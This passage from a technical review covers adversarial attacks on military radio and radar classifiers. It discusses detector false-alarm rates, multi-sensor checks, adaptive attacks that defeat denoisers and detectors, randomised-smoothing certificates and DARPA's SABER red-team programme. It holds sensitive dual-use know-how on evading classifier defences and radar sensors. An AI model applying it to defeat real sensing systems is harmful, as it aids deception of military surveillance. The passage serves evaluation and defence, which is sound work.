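| Modulation | 50 attacked and 50 clean signals | 50 clean and 50 other clean signals | 200 attacked and 200 clean signals |
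|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 0.00003 | 0.004 | Below 0.00001 |
| QPSK | 0.0004 | 0.24 | 0.00006 |
| 8PSK | 0.00007 | 0.36 | Below 0.00001 |
| 16QAM | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.014 |

A small value means the groups probably differ. With 50 signals, the test missed the attack on 16QAM and found a difference between two groups of clean BPSK signals, which would have been a false alarm. It worked better with 200 signals, but a listener would then have to collect 200 signals that are all attacked and all of the same modulation. The attack was the one-step fast gradient sign method, and it was not designed to keep the ratio normal.

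They also tested how evenly the classifier spreads its probabilities over the labels, a statistic that isn't specific to radio. The classifier usually gives one label nearly all the probability when the signal is ordinary, but often doesn't when it has been attacked. An attacker can avoid this check by continuing to adjust the perturbation until the classifier gives the wrong label nearly all the probability.

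Later work tested detectors against better-informed attackers. The hybrid defence passes the features from the network's last layer to a second classifier, which gives high scores only to inputs close to training examples. If no label scores above a threshold, the system rejects the signal. In the test, the attacker knew both parts and searched for a perturbation that would raise a wrong label above the threshold. At about −20 dB, the system did roughly 30 percentage points better than adversarial retraining alone. An earlier detector flags signals that an autoencoder can't reproduce accurately. Its accuracy fell to 10% once the attacker took it into account.

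These scores count a rejected adversarial signal as a success for the defender. That is reasonable if an operator can examine the signal by other means. But someone who disguises a radio to avoid identification may be just as satisfied with a rejection as with a wrong label. A test should therefore report correct answers, wrong answers and rejections separately.

### Why most alerts can be false

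Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean signals. If attackers perturb one signal in 10,000, then 100 of every million signals are attacked. The detector catches 95 of them, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean signals. Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts are real, or about one in 106.

In general, the share of alerts that are real is

d·q / ( d·q + f·(1 − q) )

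where d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and q the share of signals under attack. Catching every attack would barely help, since it would only improve the figure to one in 101. The false-alarm rate matters far more. With a detection rate of 95%, these are the shares of alerts that are real:

| False-alarm rate | One signal in 10,000 attacked | One signal in 100 attacked |
|---|---|---|
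| 10% | 1 in 1,054 | 1 in 11 |
| 3% | 1 in 317 | 1 in 4 |
| 1% | 1 in 106 | 1 in 2 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 2 | 99 in 100 |

Published detectors are mostly near the top of this table. The hybrid defence sets its threshold to reject 10% of clean signals. *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) reports a detector with a false-alarm rate of about 3%.

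How much the false-alarm rate matters depends on what happens after an alert. In the 2025 system, only flagged signals receive further processing, and the rest go straight to the classifier. A false alarm then uses some computing time and may reduce accuracy somewhat. If every alert went to an analyst, the same rate would make the detector useless, because the analyst would have to check hundreds of clean signals to find one attack.

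Showing that a detector has a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of clean data. If it raises no false alarms on n independent signals, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 clean signals with no false alarms. Those signals should include unusual but harmless ones, such as signals from faulty transmitters and reflections from new terrain, since these are the most likely to set off a detector.

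An operator can reduce false alarms by waiting for two alerts in a row. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 1% would fall to 0.01%. The detection rate would fall only from 95% to 90%. But a faulty transmitter that triggers the detector once will probably trigger it again, so the real improvement may be much smaller.

### Observing again or with another sensor

An operator can also collect new data on the same target from another angle, or with a different frequency, waveform or type of sensor. The attacker's change then has to work under each of these conditions. How hard that is depends on the means of attack.

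A new viewing angle changes which parts of a vehicle reflect strongly and whether the hull hides a reflector. This seriously weakens an attack designed for one direction, but it affects an attack designed for many, such as the reflector arrangements of Lemeire and colleagues, much less.

Changing a radar's frequency changes how its echoes combine. Suppose a reflector and a bright part of the vehicle are 20 cm apart along the line of sight and share a range cell. Raising a 9.6 GHz radar's frequency by 375 MHz shifts their relative phase by half a cycle, so echoes that reinforced each other now cancel. An attack that depends on this interference will probably fail. The reflector's own echo becomes only 0.3 dB stronger, so an attack that just needs a bright point in the right place can still work.

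A new waveform helps against a jammer that transmits a stored perturbation, because the new matched filter weakens signals that resemble the old pulse. It helps less against a jammer that records each pulse and sends back altered copies. It doesn't stop a reflector from returning the signal, since a reflector returns any waveform within its frequency range.

Misleading a different type of sensor usually requires a different physical change. A corner reflector hardly alters an infrared image, and painted patterns hardly affect radar. But a net that absorbs radar signals and hides heat can defeat radar and infrared sensors at once.

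As with majority votes over several looks, multiplying the attacker's success rates is only valid if the looks are independent. Suppose an attack succeeds in a single look with probability p and has to succeed in three. In a simple model, all three looks share the same outcome in a fraction c of cases and are independent in the rest:

P = c·p + (1 − c)·p³

| Success in one look | Independent looks (c = 0) | Half the cases shared (c = 0.5) | Always shared (c = 1) |
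|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 31% | 50% |
| 70% | 34% | 52% | 70% |
| 90% | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Reflectors that stay on the vehicle can cause shared failures, but so can the defender's own system. The same network may classify every look, or two separate classifiers may have learned the same unreliable cue, such as the background, from the same training images. One sensor may also direct another. If a camera examines only the places that the radar has flagged, a vehicle that hides from the radar avoids both.

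An average fooling rate isn't enough to determine how much a second look would help. If the attack failed mainly when the vehicle was viewed from a few directions, a second pass close to the first would add little, but a pass from one of those directions might expose the vehicle.

Requiring agreement also causes false alarms when there is no attack. If a classifier is right in 95% of looks and its errors are independent, it gets all three looks right only 86% of the time. It would get at least one look wrong for the other 14% of ordinary targets, and many of those would look like possible attacks.

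The defence experiments described here classify one input at a time, so they don't measure how much a second sensor would help. To find out, a tester would keep one physical attack in place, observe every target with both sensors and count how often both are wrong. Suppose the radar misidentifies 120 of 200 attacked vehicles and the camera misidentifies 80. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 48 vehicles, and the camera would be right on 72 of the radar's 120 errors. If both are in fact wrong on 75, the camera is right on only 45. The tester would also need to repeat the count without the attack, because bad weather or an unusual vehicle can mislead both sensors too.

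## Checking whether a defence holds

Researchers usually test a new defence with attacks that existed before it. A good score shows that the defence stops those attacks, but an opponent who learns of the defence will design a different attack. Testing therefore also needs an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) specifies that the attacker designs this attack after the defence is complete and obeys only the limits agreed in advance, such as the perturbation's power. If the designer then changes the defence, the attacker can design a new attack.

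### How often image defences failed

Most published image-classifier defences that were put through this kind of test did badly. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists three rounds of tests. In the earliest, Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. The 2018 paper on obfuscated gradients examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven only hid useful gradients from the attacker, and the paper broke all seven at least partly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen more, although their designers had already tried adaptive attacks on them.

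These 30 cases show that a designer's own test, even an adaptive one, is weak evidence that a defence holds. They don't give a failure rate for defences in general, because the researchers mostly chose which ones to attack.

### An adaptive test for a signal denoiser

A denoiser can stop an old attack completely and still fail against a new one of the same size. Suppose a classifier multiplies two input values by 2 and −1 and adds the results, and a positive score gives the correct label. The denoiser replaces both values with their average. The attacker may change each value by 0.1:

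| Perturbation | Values received | Score without denoiser | Score with denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09, 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Designed for the classifier alone | −0.01, 0.17 | −0.19 | 0.08 |
| Designed for the denoiser and classifier together | −0.01, −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

A perturbation designed for the classifier alone pushes the two values in opposite directions, so the denoiser removes it by averaging them. An attacker who includes the denoiser in the calculation pushes both values down instead. This second perturbation fools the defended classifier, even though it wouldn't have fooled the undefended one.

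For a real denoiser, the tester solves

maximise E_r[ L(θ, D_r(x + δ), y) ] over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where D_r is the denoiser and r stands for any random choices it makes. This is straightforward for the JiT denoiser of Liu, Wang and colleagues, which is itself a neural network. The compression system of Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic is harder to attack because choosing a codebook entry has no useful gradient. The usual remedy is to choose entries normally when computing the output, but to calculate the gradient as if that step left the signal unchanged.

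That system also chooses its entries partly at random, so a single gradient reflects only one set of choices. The tester should average the gradient over many sets at every step, which applies expectation over transformation to the defence instead of the radio channel. Averaging over 50 sets reduces the random error to about a seventh of its value for a single gradient. The tester should then score the finished perturbation with fresh random choices, because it may work only for the choices used to design it.

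Gradients can still be misleading, so the test also needs attacks that don't use the defence's own gradient. In a transfer attack, the tester trains a second denoiser and classifier, creates perturbations that fool them, and tests those perturbations on the real system. In a query attack, the tester sees only the system's outputs, tries small changes to the input, and keeps those that lower the score for the correct label.

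Evaluators should then combine the results signal by signal. For example, one attack might leave 40 of 100 signals correctly classified and another might leave 50, with only 20 correctly classified under both. An attacker who can choose the better perturbation for each signal reduces accuracy to 20%, so the evaluation should report 20% rather than 40%.

A standard set of attacks isn't enough to show that a defence holds. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied, and concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) likewise concludes that testers should design each attack by hand for the defence they are testing.

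### Whether sensor defences have failed in the same way

A brief search in early December 2026, limited to radio, found no paper that tries to break a set of published defences, as Tramèr and colleagues did for images. The lack of such papers is only weak evidence that the defences work, because few people seem to have tried to break them. In 2024, *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification* noted that only a few studies had looked at defences for modulation classifiers at all.

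In individual studies, three defences gave less protection once the attacker took them into account: the autoencoder-based detector of attacked radio signals, the band filter in Guesmi and Alouani's radar test, and the spectrogram input in Yuan and Sahay's fingerprinting test.

### Signs that the attack was too weak

A high score under attack can mean that the defence works or that the researchers ran the attack badly. One warning sign is a one-step attack that does more damage than an iterative one. With the same limit on perturbation size, the iterative attack has many steps in which to do at least as much damage, so if it does less, its step size is probably wrong or the gradient is pointing it in the wrong direction. A black-box attack that beats a white-box one suggests the same problem.

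The attack's success rate should also never fall as the power limit rises. An attacker who is allowed −10 dB can still use any perturbation of −20 dB, so a good search does at least as well with the higher limit. One-step methods can break this rule because they always use the full power allowed and may overshoot. That may be why Flowers and colleagues found that weaker perturbations sometimes worked better on 16QAM.

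A paper should also test the attack with a limit on perturbation power so high that the attack must succeed. On stored data, an attacker who knows the signal exactly and may match its power (0 dB) can cancel it, leaving an empty input whatever the modulation was. With 11 equally common modulations, no classifier can then be right more than about 9% of the time. If a paper reports 40% accuracy at 0 dB, its attack missed a perturbation that certainly exists, so its results at lower power are doubtful too. This check doesn't apply to universal perturbations, which can't cancel every signal.

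### Randomised smoothing

Attacks can show that a defence fails, but they can't prove that it holds. Randomised smoothing gives a proof for small perturbations. The system makes many copies of the signal, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If a noisy copy receives that label with probability p, and p is more than one half, no perturbation with a Euclidean norm below

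R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because 90% of a normal distribution lies below a point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean.

The proof for randomised smoothing covers the worst possible classifier. A perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and it does the most damage when the boundary of the winning label is a flat surface at right angles to the shift. If 90% of the copies get the winning label (p = 0.9), this surface is 1.28σ from the centre of the cloud, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Any smaller shift leaves more than half of the copies on the winning side, so the label stays the same. The proof holds regardless of how the network works or how the attacker designed the perturbation.

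Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the system estimates it. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) describes the usual procedure. The system picks a label using a first batch of noisy copies, then counts how often that label appears in a second batch to get a lower confidence bound for p. If the bound is above one half, the system returns the label and the radius. Otherwise it gives no answer. If 900 of 1,000 copies in the second batch get the chosen label, the bound at 95% confidence is about 0.88, so the radius is about 1.19σ instead of the 1.28σ for p = 0.9. This takes over 1,000 classifications for one signal.

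### How small the certified perturbations are

Take an input of 128 complex samples with an average power of 1. Its Euclidean norm is √128, or about 11.3. With σ = 0.1 for each I and Q value, the added noise has a power of 0.02 per sample, 17 dB below the signal. If p is 0.9, the radius is 0.1 × 1.28 = 0.128. The strongest perturbation that the certificate fully covers has a perturbation-to-signal ratio of

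10 · log₁₀(0.128² / 128) ≈ −39 dB

Many of the radio attacks described earlier used perturbations 8 to 14 dB below the signal. Even at −14 dB, a perturbation has a norm of about 2.3, which is 18 times the certified radius and means about 300 times the power. More noise or better agreement between the copies extends the certificate:

| σ | Added noise relative to signal | p | Strongest certified perturbation |
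|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −17 dB | 0.9 | −39 dB |
| 0.1 | −17 dB | 0.999 | −31 dB |
| 0.3 | −7 dB | 0.9 | −29 dB |
| 0.73 | 0 dB | 0.999 | −14 dB |

To certify a signal against a perturbation at −14 dB, the classifier would have to give 99.9% of the noisy copies the same label, with the added noise as strong as the signal. Longer inputs lower the certified ratio if σ and p stay the same. With 1,024 samples, the first row of the table would give −48 dB, although a longer input may also help the classifier tolerate more noise.

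Image certificates have a similar problem because, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, they typically cover only some of the changes too small for people to see. They also don't cover a bright reflector in a radar image, or changes that are large by the certificate's measure of size but leave the signal useful, such as a phase rotation.

A certified label can still be wrong. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* mentions the "Shadow Attack", which was designed to break certified defences. It uses perturbations that are larger than the certified radius but that people hardly notice, and the altered image can receive a certificate for the wrong label.

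### Smoothing for modulation classifiers

Kim and colleagues first used smoothing only in training, adding ten noisy copies of each signal. With σ at 0.001 or 0.005, the classifier was more accurate than the original at every perturbation strength they tried. Part of this gain may be unrelated to protection from attacks, because their network had more parameters than training examples and they expected extra data to help anyway.

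Kim and colleagues then classified 20 noisy copies of each attacked signal. In one case, the classifier labelled 14 copies of a 64QAM signal correctly and six as 16QAM. If the two labels were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 11.5% of the time, so the system declined to answer. In another case, the classifier labelled all 20 copies correctly, and the researchers describe the result as certified with 95% confidence.

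However, their test only establishes which label is more common among the noisy copies and doesn't give a radius. Even when all 20 copies agree, the lower bound for p is 0.86, so with their σ of 0.001 the radius would be about 0.0011. Converting that to decibels requires the signal's norm on the same scale.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Randomized Smoothing*, combined randomized smoothing with a low-pass filter. They found that signals in RadioML 2016.10A have most of their energy at low frequencies, while common perturbations spread theirs over a wider range of frequencies. Training on filtered signals alone raised accuracy under attack by 20% on average, and they report that filtering and smoothing together outperformed both adversarial training and ordinary smoothing.

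The filter itself separates the signal from the perturbation only slightly. On average, it weakened the perturbation by 2.5 dB and the signal by 1.9 dB. For single-sideband AM, it weakened the signal by 9.8 dB and the perturbation by only 3.0 dB, which helps the attacker. An attacker who knows about the filter can also keep the perturbation within the band that the filter passes.

The certificate accounts for such an attacker. If the filter comes after the added noise, the formula for the radius stays the same. If it comes before, the radius is divided by the filter's greatest amplification, which is 1 for a filter that passes some frequencies unchanged and amplifies none. Such a filter can therefore enlarge the radius only indirectly, by helping the classifier give the same label to more of the noisy copies.

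### From classifiers to whole systems

A deployed system also includes sensors, software updates and operators, and an attacker can get in several ways. Under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is responsible for checking that autonomous weapons under the office's oversight have met standards for testing in realistic conditions, including possible action by an adversary. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, quotes this rule but warns that testers can't try every attack. It recommends that they work closely with red teams, specialists who play the opponent, and test the monitors used to detect falling performance in service. It also notes that ordinary attacks on software and networks are often the greater threat.

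In March 2025, DARPA announced SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a programme to build such a red team. DARPA's *SABER* page states that adversarial attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", so the risks to battlefield systems remain largely unknown.

In DARPA's Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) programme, the attacking team may combine physical objects, adversarial examples, computer intrusion and electronic warfare, and may attack any part of the system that affects the AI, including its training data. The call for proposals (2025) says the team will get no passwords, model weights or pre-installed backdoors in advance. The SABER FAQ (2025) adds that the exercises will compare several levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box". The programme assesses weaknesses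 and doesn't develop defences.

There are to be two exercises of nine months, each with four experiments lasting about a week. In the first, the red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle. In the second, it tries to make drones fail their missions. DARPA scores the team with

1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

where P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of the attack on a scale up to 1, and the θs are weights that add up to 1. The target is a 40% improvement by the end of each exercise.

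A higher score doesn't necessarily mean a more damaging attack. Suppose the weights are equal, the vehicle keeps 80% of its speed, and time and cost both start at 1, giving a score of 1.07. If the team halves the time and cost but the vehicle still keeps 80% of its speed, the score rises 56%, to 1.67. Anyone using SABER's results to judge a system should therefore look at P separately.

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports contracts of $4.7 million for Lockheed Martin and $3.9 million for BAE Systems, both from February 2026. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. HigherGov, which tracks government contracts, lists Lockheed Martin's as running from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028.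 If the programme started on that first date and keeps to its announced timetable, the first exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027 and the second from March to November 2027. A brief search in early December 2026 found no published results. Few may ever appear, because participants need a security clearance and DARPA must approve any publication.

SABER will probably reveal more about cameras than about the classifiers described here. DARPA expects the ground vehicle to carry optical and thermal sensors, GPS, lidar (which measures distance with a laser) and radar. The radar is presumably for navigation, not for recognising a tank. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) lists optical sensors for the drone, with thermal sensors optional. Neither list includes SAR or sonar. However, DARPA said that an attack on a drone's AI-based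 radio receiver could be in scope if the drone's AI depends on that receiver.

### A checklist

For a published attack or defence:

| Question | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| Whose signal carries the perturbation, and what does the attacker know? | The paper says only "black-box" or "physical" |
| How much of the real path did the perturbation travel? | Only the clean signals went through the air or water |
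| Are the test vehicles, ships or transmitters new to the classifier? | Random division of one set of recordings |
| What is the clean accuracy under the same conditions? | Only accuracy under attack appears |
| How strong is the perturbation, and where was it measured? | No signal-to-noise ratio, or a limit with no signal scale |
| What does an undesigned change of equal power do? | No control, or a control tested only in software |
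| Does the altered signal still do its job? | No bit error rate, range measurement or count of false targets |
| Did the attack include the whole defence? | The perturbations target the bare classifier |
| Does the attack succeed when its strength is unlimited? | The curve levels off far above guessing |
| How often does a detector reject clean signals? | Rejections count as correct answers, or the clean sample is small |
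| How large is the certified radius in decibels? | The paper calls a result "certified" but gives no radius |

For a system offered for service:

1. Before the test, write down which attackers the system must withstand and how much loss of performance is acceptable.
2. Test the complete system with its own sensor, on targets and in places that the developer hasn't used.
3. Let an independent red team design attacks for this system, with several levels of access, and include at least one kind of attack that the developer didn't train against.
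4. Measure the effect on the task, such as missed vehicles or wrong countermeasures, as well as on the classifier's accuracy.
5. Make the classifier fail on purpose and check that the monitor notices and that operators have another way to do the job.
6. Repeat the relevant tests after any change to the model, the defence or the sensor's software.
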